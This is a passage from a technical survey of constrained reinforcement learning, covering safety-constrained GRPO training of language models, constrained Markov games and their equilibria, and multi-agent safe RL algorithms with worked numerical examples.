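Suppose two answers to a dangerous request have harm probabilities p of 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is 1 − p − λp, where λ is the multiplier. With λ = 0, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4. With λ = 4, they are 0 and −2. GRPO converts both pairs to 1 and −1, so the larger multiplier does not change the update. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) reports this effect in a model that takes both images and text. The multiplier rose above 3, but the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of test prompts, compared with 8.9% without a limit.

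*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. Costs are 0 or 1, so the limit is a violation rate and safe answers can't have negative costs. In the ten-prompt example, the average cost would be 0.2, which fails any limit below 20%. A model could still commit all its permitted violations on one dangerous topic, as the delivery robot did in fog. Girgis and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, driving and mathematics, but not on harmful text.

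Han applied this version of GRPO to safety with two limits: 10% harmful answers to dangerous requests and 10% refusals of harmless ones. The scoring model estimated refusals at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. To bring an estimate with that bias down to 10%, the true refusal rate would have to be

0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06,

which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and discouraged refusals that were already rare. Han corrected the scores used for the penalties and multiplier updates by fitting them to about 200 labelled answers for each type of judgement. Averaged over three training runs, the share of harmful answers was 8.9% without a limit, 7.6% with uncorrected scores and 4.8% with corrected ones.

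The corrected method reduced the rate of harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8% on another set of attacks, which the model had not seen in training. The reduced rate was still above the 10% limit, which applied only to the training prompts.

### Use by major laboratories

Researchers still usually use the average constraint. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard objective for constrained RLHF. However, there appears to be no public evidence that a major laboratory trains a production model under a CMDP limit.

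The closest published account from OpenAI, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), reports that safety training for GPT-5 used a reward that penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. This puts harm into the reward instead of limiting it with a separate constraint. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI had criticised putting harm into the reward in 2019.

According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a team at Meta has proposed Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, in which rules and language models judge whether answers meet several constraints. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) constrains the probability that an answer satisfies every requirement, rather than average harm. This is evidence that a major laboratory has researched such methods, not that it uses them in a product. Laboratories rarely publish complete training recipes,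 so some may use constrained methods without saying so.

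## Constraints in games between several agents

In a constrained Markov game, several agents act in the same environment. The next state, the rewards and the costs can all depend on the joint action, which is the combination of actions the agents choose at that step. Each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ and its own policy πᵢ. The agents choose independently once they have seen the state, so the probability of a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is a product:

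π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | s).

The agents may share one reward, as a team does, or have opposite or partly conflicting rewards. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) distinguishes common constraints, which apply to all agents alike, from playerwise constraints, where each agent has its own costs and limits. A cap on the total emissions of several countries is a common constraint, while a limit on one network user's delay is playerwise, even though the delay depends on how much traffic the others send.

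In an ordinary CMDP, the model alone determines which policies are feasible, but in a game, feasibility also depends on what the other agents do. A car that crosses a junction at full speed may be safe only if the other cars stop.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. When agents' constraints depend on one another's policies, the solution is instead a generalised Nash equilibrium. The joint policy then satisfies every constraint, and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying its own constraints. Gérard Debreu introduced games with such linked constraints in 1952, according to *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025).

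### Two robots with one limit

Suppose the delivery company runs two robots, each with its own choice between a short and a long road, and each makes one trip a day. The company sets a single limit of 0.04 on their expected collisions per day. If the robots take the short road with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the constraint is

0.1p₁ + 0.1p₂ ≤ 0.04, or p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.4.

Robot i earns 6 + 4pᵢ. If p₁ + p₂ is below 0.4, either robot can gain by using the short road more often. Once the sum reaches 0.4, neither can do so without breaking the limit, and using it less often would lose reward. Every split that uses the whole limit is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium:

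| p₁ | p₂ | Reward of robot 1 | Reward of robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 6 | 7.6 |

The theory does not say which robot gets the allowance. In the first row, people on robot 1's route bear all of the risk.

A variational equilibrium is a generalised Nash equilibrium in which all agents have the same multiplier on the shared constraint. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) studies how fast agents can learn one. In this example, every split of the allowance is a variational equilibrium with a multiplier of 40, so requiring equal multipliers does not narrow the options. It does if the robots' gains differ. If robot 2 earns 14 on the short road instead of 10, the only variational equilibrium gives robot 2 the whole allowance, with a multiplier of 80 and a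 total reward of 15.2. Giving robot 1 the whole allowance is still a generalised Nash equilibrium, but the total reward is only 13.6.

The company could avoid the game by giving each robot its own limit of 0.02. Each would then face an ordinary CMDP, but the total reward would be 14.4, because half of the allowance would go to the robot that gains less from it.

### When an equilibrium exists

Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz proved in 2000 that a finite constrained Markov game with discounted costs has a generalised Nash equilibrium in stationary policies, even if each agent has its own constraints. They assumed a strong Slater condition: whatever the other agents do, each agent has a policy that satisfies its constraints by some margin. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) uses a similar condition for games that eventually end and have more general state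 spaces. Stationary policies may not be enough when costs are long-run averages. Altman et al. (2008) note that equilibrium strategies in stochastic games may need to depend on the whole history.

The strong Slater condition is often unrealistic. In traffic, Ni and colleagues note, it would require each vehicle to be able to avoid collisions however the others drove. But they show that the existence theorem for playerwise constraints can fail without it. In their example, two players each choose 1 or 2, and both earn a reward of 1 if the first chooses 1 and the second chooses 2. The first player's constraint requires both to choose 1 at least half the time, and the second player's constraint requires the rewarded outcome at least a third of the time.

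Some joint policies satisfy both constraints, but none of them is an equilibrium, because the second player can always gain by choosing 2 every time, which breaks only the first player's constraint. If both constraints applied to both players, the second player could not make this change. It would then be an equilibrium for the first player to always choose 1 and the second to choose 1 or 2 with equal probability, since neither could gain without breaking a constraint.

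The two delivery robots have equilibria even though they fail the strong Slater condition. They fail it because the expected cost is at least 0.1 whenever robot 2 always takes the short road, whatever robot 1 does. Ni and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium exists under common constraints if a weaker condition holds, but the robots fail that condition too. It requires each agent, at any policy exactly on the limit, to be able to mix in a little of every possible change. A robot that never uses the short road can't start using it even a little when the other robot has the whole allowance.

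The robots' equilibria exist for a simpler reason, which is that their game is a potential game. In such a game, when one agent changes its policy, a single function Φ of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward. For the robots, Φ can be 4p₁ + 4p₂. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that any policy that maximises Φ under common constraints is a generalised Nash equilibrium. If an agent could feasibly increase its expected reward by changing its policy, the change would also raise Φ, which is already at its maximum. The argument requires only that some feasible policy exists. It covers teams with a shared reward and some games with conflicting interests, such as traffic congestion.

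### Why the linear program fails

If a designer treats a team as one agent that chooses joint actions, the problem is an ordinary CMDP, which a linear program can solve. The solution assigns a probability to each joint action, but agents that choose independently can't produce every such distribution.

Suppose the robots share a short road that is safe for one of them, but they collide with probability 0.1 if both take it. The constraint is now 0.1p₁p₂ ≤ 0.04, or p₁p₂ ≤ 0.4. The policies (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) are both feasible. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures puts both robots on the short road with probability 0.4 and each robot there alone with probability 0.3, so each uses it 70% of the time. But if each robot independently chooses the short road with probability 0.7, both are there with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which exceeds the limit of 0.4. No pair of independent policies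 has the mixed occupancy measure, so the set of measures that such pairs can achieve is not convex.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out what independence adds to the linear program. For two agents, the occupancy measure x must satisfy

x(s, a₁, a₂) · x(s) = x(s, a₁) · x(s, a₂)

for every state and joint action, where x(s), x(s, a₁) and x(s, a₂) are totals over the missing actions. These equations are quadratic, and Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the resulting problem.

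A team without a cost limit doesn't need to coordinate random choices, because some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Coordinating them becomes a problem when a constraint makes randomisation necessary.

### Multipliers in potential games

For a single agent, the duality gap is zero because the agent can achieve any mixture of occupancy measures. Alatur and colleagues show with a small game that this result does not extend to independent agents. Two agents share a reward, and each chooses 1 or 2. They earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. Both choosing 2 has a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 1/2. If the agents choose 2 with probabilities q₁ and q₂, the problem is to

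maximise 3 − q₁ − q₂ + 3q₁q₂ subject to q₁q₂ ≤ 1/2.

The best solution is q₁ = q₂ = √½ ≈ 0.71, with a value of about 3.09. In the dual problem, the Lagrangian is 3 + λ/2 if both agents choose 1 and 4 − λ/2 if both choose 2. These are equal at λ = 1, where the dual value is 3.5, so the duality gap is about 0.41.

The dual value is the reward the team could earn if both agents saw the same coin flip. If both chose 1 on heads and 2 on tails, they would earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of 1/2. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for teams, showing that the duality gap is positive exactly when independent agents cannot carry out any optimal joint policy.

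At λ = 1, the Lagrangian reaches its maximum when both agents choose 1 and also when both choose 2. The first outcome is feasible but earns only 3, and the second has twice the permitted cost. A method that solves the dual problem could return either.

This can happen even when the duality gap is zero. Alatur and colleagues change the reward for differing choices from 2 to 3, which makes the best feasible reward and the dual value both 3.5. At λ = 1, every joint policy then has the same Lagrangian value, including the infeasible one where both agents choose 2. The policy where both agents choose at random with equal probability also maximises the Lagrangian. It is feasible but not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always choosing 2.

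A single agent can avoid this problem by drawing one of its saved policies at random, but the agents in a team must all draw the same one. In the original game, suppose the agents have saved "both choose 1" and "both choose 2". They earn 3.5 on average if they share one draw, but only 2.75 if each draws separately, because their choices then differ half the time.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) state in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that a strong Slater condition makes the gap zero in potential games. The example above shows that this theorem is wrong as stated. The example meets the condition, because either agent can bring the cost to zero by choosing 1, whatever the other does, yet the gap is 0.41. The proof assumes that the distributions the agents can produce form a convex set, which is not true when their policies are independent.

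Chen and colleagues also analyze how a positive gap affects the usual primal-dual algorithm. Their bound on its constraint violation includes a term equal to twice the gap, which more iterations do not reduce. In one of their examples, every policy the algorithm generates is infeasible. A method without multipliers improves a violated constraint if there is one and the reward otherwise, and it gets close to the best policy from suitable starting points. In a second example, the primal-dual algorithm finds the best policy in one iteration, while the other method's policies can remain infeasible throughout.

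*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (2025) keeps the multiplier but does not keep the policy fixed. The agents solve a sequence of penalised games as the multiplier changes, and their solutions form an equilibrium that varies over time. In the game with the 0.41 gap, a team that found the best joint action for each λ would choose 2 together when λ was below 1 and 1 together when λ was above 1. Over time it could average 3.5 at a cost of 1/2, because the shared multiplier would coordinate the agents' choices as the shared coin did.

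### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues avoid the dual problem with an algorithm called CA-CMPG, in which the agents take turns:

1. Start from a feasible joint policy.
2. Let each agent find a nearly optimal feasible policy while the others keep theirs fixed. This is an ordinary CMDP.
3. Adopt only the change that gains its agent the most.
4. Repeat until no agent has found a gain above ε/2.

Every change the algorithm adopts raises Φ by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can rise by at most nH in total, so the algorithm stops within 2nH/ε rounds. For two agents, ten steps and ε = 0.1, that is 400 rounds. The final policy is feasible, and no agent can gain more than ε by a feasible change. If there is only one constraint, the agents can find a starting policy by minimising the cost as in an ordinary MDP.

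The result can still be a poor or unequal equilibrium. In the two-choice game, a team that starts with both agents choosing 1 stays there and earns 3 instead of 3.09. If both delivery robots start on the long road, the first to switch uses the whole allowance of 0.4 and leaves none for the other.

In a test, two agents had to reach a target on a grid of 16 squares while keeping expected collisions to at most 0.1. The agents collided with probability 0.1 under the policies CA-CMPG found, but every time under one solution of the dual problem.

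These guarantees assume that the agents know the transition probabilities. If they have to learn them from a generative model, the number of samples grows like H⁸/(ε³ζ²), where ζ is the margin that every agent can secure whatever the others do. Without a generative model, keeping exploration safe raises the dependence on ε from 1/ε³ to 1/ε⁵. For ε = 0.1, this factor increases from 1,000 to 100,000. Neither learning result covers the two delivery robots with separate roads, because their ζ is negative (0.04 − 0.1 = −0.06).

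Taking turns also requires coordination during training. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes that requirement with a method that also needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples. For potential games whose state doesn't change, *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* gives an independent method that needs on the order of 1/ε³ iterations if the agents know their exact gradients. This method adds a penalty that grows without bound as the agents approach the constraint limit. Both methods need a feasible starting policy.

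### Correlated equilibria

If agents can't coordinate their random choices, a mediator can do it for them. The mediator draws a joint action from a joint policy and privately tells each agent its own action. The joint policy is a constrained correlated equilibrium if it satisfies the constraints and no agent can gain by departing from its instructions in a way that still satisfies them.

A mediator could send both robots down the shared short road with probability 0.4 and each one alone with probability 0.3. Each robot would then earn 8.8, and neither could earn more by deviating without violating a constraint. Robots that choose independently can match this total of 17.6 only if one earns 10 and the other 7.6.

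The definition has to cover random departures as well as deterministic ones. Suppose the original, single delivery robot always takes the long road. Its only deterministic alternative is always to take the short road, which is infeasible, so the policy would pass a test that checked only deterministic departures. But taking the short road with probability 0.4 is feasible and raises the reward from 6 to 7.6. Ni and colleagues prove that it is enough to check random departures that depend on the current state, the time step and the agent's instruction, without also checking those that use the whole history.

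In games without constraints, correlated equilibria are attractive because they are easy to compute. A linear program finds one for any game given as a table of payoffs. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for it.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraints remove this advantage. When each player's allowed strategies depend on the others' strategies, finding even one correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete too. Finding the one with the highest total reward was already known to be NP-hard. The problem is hard partly because the feasible departures change with the joint policy, so a mixture of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* (2023) studies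 a special case in which the cost of a departure depends only on the departure itself. The set of equilibria is then convex, and a learning algorithm finds an equilibrium with error of order 1/√T after T rounds.

Ni and colleagues leave open whether common constraints, like the robots' shared limit, are easier than playerwise ones. Equilibria can also be hard to find without linked constraints. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a flat-sided region instead of an entry in a table. Weaker equilibria that rule out fewer kinds of deviation remain tractable.

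### Opponents with constraints

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player might benefit from making the opponent violate its constraints. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* (Altman, Sarkar and Solan, 2007) argues that the game is therefore not well defined until the designer specifies how each player values the other's constraints. An aggressive player tries above all to make the opponent violate them, while an indifferent player cares only about its own payoff. In the aggressive case, an equilibrium need not exist.

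In one type of game between indifferent players, only the second player's actions affect the next state. For any fixed policy of the first player, the second player faces a CMDP. The first player's policy changes the payoffs in that CMDP but not its transitions, so a single linear program can find both players' optimal policies. This works only if the second player's constrained costs do not depend on the first player's actions. Otherwise the program contains products of multipliers and action probabilities, so it is no longer linear.

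Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider opponents who must learn the transition probabilities. Each player moves through its own states, unaffected by the other, and their combined resource use counts against a shared budget. The constraint is therefore linear in the two occupancy measures, as it was for the robots with separate roads. The paper's algorithm keeps both regret and total violation within order √T over T episodes.

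Ding and colleagues allow rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next but require costs to have fixed averages. They cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violation sublinear if an adversary also chooses the constraints. They use the weaker measure of violation, in which costs below the limit in some episodes cancel costs above it in others.

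## Learning algorithms for teams of agents under constraints

Treating a team as one agent makes its problem an ordinary CMDP, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten have almost ten million. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, point out that agents who update their policies one at a time avoid this growth. Each agent compares only its own actions while the others keep theirs fixed, so ten agents compare a total of 50 actions per state.

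A team trained as one agent still needs a central controller after training, so most algorithms give each agent its own policy. The algorithms use data from the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations.

### Updating agents in sequence

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) extends CPO to teams with an algorithm called MACPO. The algorithm assumes that the agents share one reward but that each has its own costs and limits. An agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. Other agents can still raise its later costs by changing the state, as when a car runs a red light and the resulting traffic endangers people further away.

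If all the agents update at once, the team's reward can fall. Suppose two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway. The team earns 0 while both wait and 1 if one goes through, but it loses 1 if both try and get stuck. Each robot would raise the team's reward by 1 by going while the other waits. If both switch to going at once, the reward falls from 0 to −1.

MACPO instead updates the agents in a random order, and each takes account of the new policies of those before it. This relies on the advantage decomposition, which for two agents is

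A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂).

A₁ is the advantage of agent 1's action while agent 2 follows its old policy, and A₂ is the further advantage of agent 2's action once agent 1's action is known. At the doorway, A₁ is 1 if robot 1 goes. A₂ is then −1 − 1 = −2 if robot 2 goes too, so robot 2 keeps waiting. The two terms add up to −1, the joint advantage of both going. With more agents, there is one term for each, and the joint advantage is positive if every agent makes its own term positive.

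The algorithm multiplies the joint advantage by the ratio of new to old probabilities for the actions of agents that have already updated, so it doesn't need a separate critic for each term.

### Protecting the other agents' limits

An agent's update must also not push a teammate over its limit. Gu and colleagues use the following bound on agent i's new expected cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + Sᵢ + νᵢ (D₁ + … + Dₙ), where νᵢ = 4γεᵢ/(1 − γ)².

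Sᵢ is the change in cost that a CPO-style surrogate predicts from agent i's own new policy. D₁ to Dₙ are each agent's largest KL divergence, in any state, between its old and new policies. εᵢ is the largest absolute value of agent i's cost advantage.

In this bound, teammates affect agent i's cost only through the size of their policy changes. Before each agent's turn, MACPO therefore calculates how far each teammate's cost is below its limit, after allowing for the updates already made, and divides this by the teammate's ν. The smallest result is the size of the agent's trust region. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ν is 39,600. If the teammate closest to its limit is 1 unit of cost below it, the trust region is about 0.000025.

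Gu and colleagues state in a theorem that every policy in the resulting sequence meets all the limits and that the reward never falls. The starting policy must be feasible, or the formula can give a negative size for the trust region.

However, the bound is wrong as stated, and the cost guarantee depends on it. Suppose robot 1 is parked and can only switch its lights on or off, which affects nothing. Robot 2 can drive past robot 1 or hit it, and a hit adds one unit to robot 1's cost at the next step. Robot 1's actions never change its cost, so its cost advantage is always zero, and so are S₁ and ν₁. The bound then implies that robot 1's cost cannot rise whatever robot 2 does, but the cost rises if robot 2 starts hitting robot 1.

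The proof wrongly applies a theorem about joint actions to the advantage of one agent's action, which leaves out the direct effect of the teammates' changes. Smaller updates don't remove the problem, because this effect shrinks in proportion to the change in action probabilities, while the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of that change. The argument about reward uses the joint advantage and doesn't have this gap. But it assumes that each agent may always keep its old policy, which requires the old policy to be feasible.

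### The practical versions

The algorithm that Gu and colleagues tested drops most of this protection. It can't compute the largest KL divergence over all states, so it limits the average over visited states instead. It also uses a fixed trust region, set to 0.0065 in the walking and running tasks, about 260 times the value in the example above. Each agent checks only its own costs, using CPO's linear and quadratic approximations, and no longer leaves a margin for its teammates. If an update would put the agent over its limit, the agent takes a recovery step, as in CPO.

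MAPPO-Lagrangian, introduced in the same paper, applies PPO-Lagrangian to each agent in sequence. Unlike the single-agent method, it resets each agent's multipliers at the start of that agent's turn and adjusts them over five gradient steps. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five steps may be too few early in training.

### Tests on divided robots

To compare the methods, Gu and colleagues built Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which several agents control different joints of one simulated robot. In one version of the ant task, four agents control two joints each. The ant incurs a cost of 1 whenever it topples or comes within 1.8 metres of a wall, and a two-legged "half-cheetah" incurs the same cost within 9 metres of a moving obstacle. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limits were 0.2 for the ant, 1 for a longer robot made of several ants and 5 for the half-cheetah.

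In five training runs per method, both safe algorithms quickly brought the cost close to zero, while three methods without constraints kept violating the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, and on the ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO, the unconstrained method it is based on. Neither safe method beat the best unconstrained method on any task. The initial policies were unsafe, so the theorem does not apply to these runs, and they are evidence only about the practical algorithms.

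MACPO did less well in later tests. Li and Azizan limited the half-cheetah's speed and tilt instead of using an obstacle, and MACPO had difficulty learning a policy that did not violate these limits.

### Using only nearby agents

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian train critics on the joint state of the whole team, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of 100 agents has 10 local states, the team has 10¹⁰⁰ joint states. When agents mainly affect their neighbours, each agent can instead use information only from agents at most κ links away in a network. If the agents form a line and κ = 3, each one uses the states of at most seven agents, including itself, which have at most 10⁷ combinations.

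Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, truncate both the policies and the value estimates in this way. They fill in arbitrary values for agents outside the neighbourhood, on the assumption that an agent's influence falls exponentially with distance. If the states of those distant agents can change an agent's action probabilities by at most cφ^κ in total, truncating the policies changes each agent's occupancy measure by at most

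n c φ^κ / (1 − γ)²,

where n is the number of agents and φ is below 1.

Each extra link therefore multiplies the bound by φ, but the bound can be very large when κ is small. With 100 agents, c = 1, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, it is 1,250 at κ = 3. Each occupancy measure here sums to 10, so two of them can differ by at most 20, and a bound of 1,250 rules nothing out. The bound doesn't fall below 0.1 until κ = 17, when an agent in the middle of a line needs information from 34 others. The true error may be much smaller, since the bound is for the worst case.

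*Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to sequential updates. Its method, Scal-MAPPO-L, truncates the advantage function and combines a bound on the information lost with the trust-region bound to give each agent an objective it can optimise locally. On Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, performance improved considerably once κ reached 3, and in some tasks it matched or exceeded that of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

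One of those tasks was the ant with four agents. In a connected network of four, any two agents are at most three links apart. If κ counts links between agents, truncating at κ = 3 discards no information in that task, so the result there does not show that local information is enough.

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* notes that neighbourhood methods work only if a disturbance to one agent has a weak long-run effect on distant agents. Some systems don't meet this condition, such as a convoy in which hard braking by the first truck can affect the last one. The usual test for the condition assumes the worst joint action, so it can reject a system whose agents would never take that action under their actual policy. A shared limit can also connect distant agents that don't otherwise affect each other. Under a cap on total emissions, for example, each factory's allowance depends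 on what every other factory emits.

### Dividing a joint cost

Some costs depend on several agents jointly. A drone can't tell from its own position alone whether it is too close to another drone, and when two drones are too close, the distance between them doesn't show which should have moved. Training can assign both drones the full cost, but then both learn to give way, even when only one needs to.

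The agents in Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo have the same problem, because the cost depends on the position of a torso that they all move. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) illustrates the problem with three warehouse robots pushing a large package towards an obstacle. One robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If training penalises all three equally, their corrections conflict and the package stops moving.

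SafeDiSTL divides the blame according to each robot's influence:

1. The designer writes the joint constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. An example is that the package must always stay clear of obstacles.
2. The cost of an episode is its worst violation. As in SCPO, each step is charged only for the amount by which it increases the worst violation so far.
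3. A differentiable simulator calculates how strongly a small change in each robot's action would affect the worst violation.
4. The method divides each step's charge in proportion to these sensitivities.

Suppose a step increases the worst violation by 0.03 and the three robots' sensitivities are 4, 1 and 1. Their shares of the increase are then two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. SafeDiSTL multiplies each share by the number of robots, so the robots' costs are 0.06, 0.015 and 0.015, which average 0.03. The multiplier λ still depends on the undivided cost, so dividing the cost changes what each robot learns but not the limit.

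Zheng and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with six training runs each. In transport, three agents pushed a package past an obstacle. In navigation, four agents had to stay close enough together to communicate. In traffic, six outer regions sent vehicles through a central region with limited capacity. An episode counted as a "safe success" if the team reached its goal without ever violating a constraint.

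| Method | Transport: episodes without a violation | Transport: safe success | Navigation: episodes without a violation | Navigation: safe success | Traffic: trips relative to MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 10% | 9% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| MACPO | 9% | 0% | 31% | 4% | 48% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 7% | 57% | 33% | 43% |
| SafeDiSTL with equal blame | 74% | 0.2% | 3% | 3% | 79% |
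| SafeDiSTL | 82% | 36% | 55% | 44% | 71% |

Comparison with the equal-blame version gives the clearest evidence for dividing the cost, because the older methods also used a different cost and, in transport, separate networks for each agent. In transport, equal blame kept most episodes free of violations, but the package almost never reached its goal, which is consistent with the deadlock in the warehouse example. A different way of updating the multiplier raised safe success to 5.6%, but this was far below 36%.

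Dividing the blame did not help in traffic, where the version with equal blame completed more trips. Both versions spent at most 0.5% as much time above the limit as MAPPO did. SafeDiSTL also did poorly in transport with three obstacles, where 3.5% of episodes were safe successes and 17% were free of violations, compared with 21% free of violations for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The method needs a differentiable simulator, or many extra simulations to estimate the same sensitivities, and contact between objects makes this harder. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures how much a robot influences the violation but not in which direction. A robot pushing the package away from the obstacle can therefore get as much blame as one pushing it towards the obstacle. The limit still applies to an average over episodes, and nearly half of SafeDiSTL's navigation episodes contained a violation.

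### Averages over agents and pairs

A team's average cost also doesn't show whether the risk always falls on the same agent or pair. Ten drones form 45 pairs. Suppose the operator accepts an average of 0.045 near misses per flight across the fleet, expecting each pair to account for 0.001. A single pair could account for all 0.045 while the other 44 pairs have no near misses.

Separate limits for each drone reduce this problem but don't remove it. Each drone belongs to nine pairs, so its limit would be 0.009. Two drones could have all their allowed near misses with each other, at nine times the intended risk for a pair. To rule this out, the operator needs a limit for each pair, which means 45 limits for this fleet and 4,950 for a fleet of 100 drones. Even then, each limit applies to an average over flights, so a pair could meet its limit and still have all its near misses in fog.

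Ying and colleagues give each agent its own constraint, which they describe as stricter and easier to interpret than limiting the average over agents. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues go further and define safety as zero constraint violation.

The epigraph form is a standard way to rewrite a constrained problem without a Lagrange multiplier. It sets a target z for the quantity the team wants to minimise, such as travel time. For each z, the agents minimise the larger of the worst safety violation and the amount by which that quantity exceeds z. The smallest z for which this minimised value is zero or less is the best result the team can achieve safely.

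### Two policies for each agent

Li and Azizan also require safety in every state the team visits. In their multi-agent dual policy iteration, each agent has a safety policy that ignores the reward and a task policy that pursues it. The designer supplies a function h that is negative in unsafe states. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the safety value of every state, which is the smallest discounted value of h that the team will encounter from there under its current safety policies.
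2. Let each agent in turn change its safety policy to raise this value, given the others' latest policies.
3. Mark the states with a non-negative safety value as the known safe set.
4. Inside this set, let each agent in turn improve its task policy, using only actions that keep the next state in the set. Outside it, each agent copies its safety policy.

In step 4, an agent always has at least one allowed action, because its current action keeps the team in the set. Each agent must choose an action that is safe in combination with the others' current actions, so one agent's choice cannot leave the next without a safe action. The known safe set can grow as the safety policies improve, but it never shrinks.

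The safety value also avoids the error in RCRL's discounted formula, which could make a state look feasible long before an unavoidable crash. In Li and Azizan's version, discounting shrinks a future violation but keeps its sign negative. If h is −1 at the crash and γ = 0.99, the value 500 steps earlier is about −0.0065. The exact value therefore still marks the state as unsafe, but a neural network approximating it could easily output zero instead.

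For finite problems with exact updates, Li and Azizan prove that the task policies converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, but the team might still do better if several agents changed their policies together. The same limitation applies to the safe set. For example, two drones might be carrying a beam towards a wall. The beam hits the wall if both stay level, falls if only one climbs, and clears the wall if both climb. If both safety policies initially keep the drones level and a fall is as bad as a crash, neither drone can improve the outcome by changing only its own policy, so the algorithm marks the state as unsafe. It would have marked the same state as safe if both initial policies had made the drones climb. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the result depends on the initial policies and the order of updates.

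Their deep learning version, MADAC, replaces the exact values with neural networks and enforces the constraint with a multiplier for each agent, but it loses the convergence guarantee. They tested it with five random seeds on three simulated robots, each divided between agents in two ways. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian and had as few violations or fewer, though MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe on the half-cheetah. MADAC still broke the speed limit heavily early in training, before it learned to slow down.

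Part of the difference in reward probably comes from the underlying learning algorithm. MADAC builds on HASAC, an unconstrained method that reuses old experience, while the other two safe methods learn only from new data. On the ant tasks, MADAC also earned far more reward than HAPPO, an unconstrained method that learns only from new data, and MADAC's safety mechanism can't explain that gap.

### Barrier functions and filters for several agents

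A safety filter designed for one agent can fail when the obstacle is another agent. Suppose two cars are driving towards each other at 20 m/s, 60 metres apart, and can each brake at 5 m/s². A filter that treats the other car as a fixed obstacle accepts this state, because each car needs only 40 metres to stop. Together they need 80, so a crash is already unavoidable. A correct barrier function for the pair is

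B = x − v₁²/10 − v₂²/10,

where x is the distance between them and v₁ and v₂ are their speeds. Here it is 60 − 40 − 40 = −20. Neither car can calculate it without knowing the other's speed.

Graph-based methods represent agents as points in a network and link those close enough to affect each other, so each agent can apply such a test using its neighbours' states. *Discrete GCBF proximal policy optimization for multi-agent safe optimal control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) combines barrier functions with multi-agent reinforcement learning, so that agents learn both to complete a shared task and to avoid danger.

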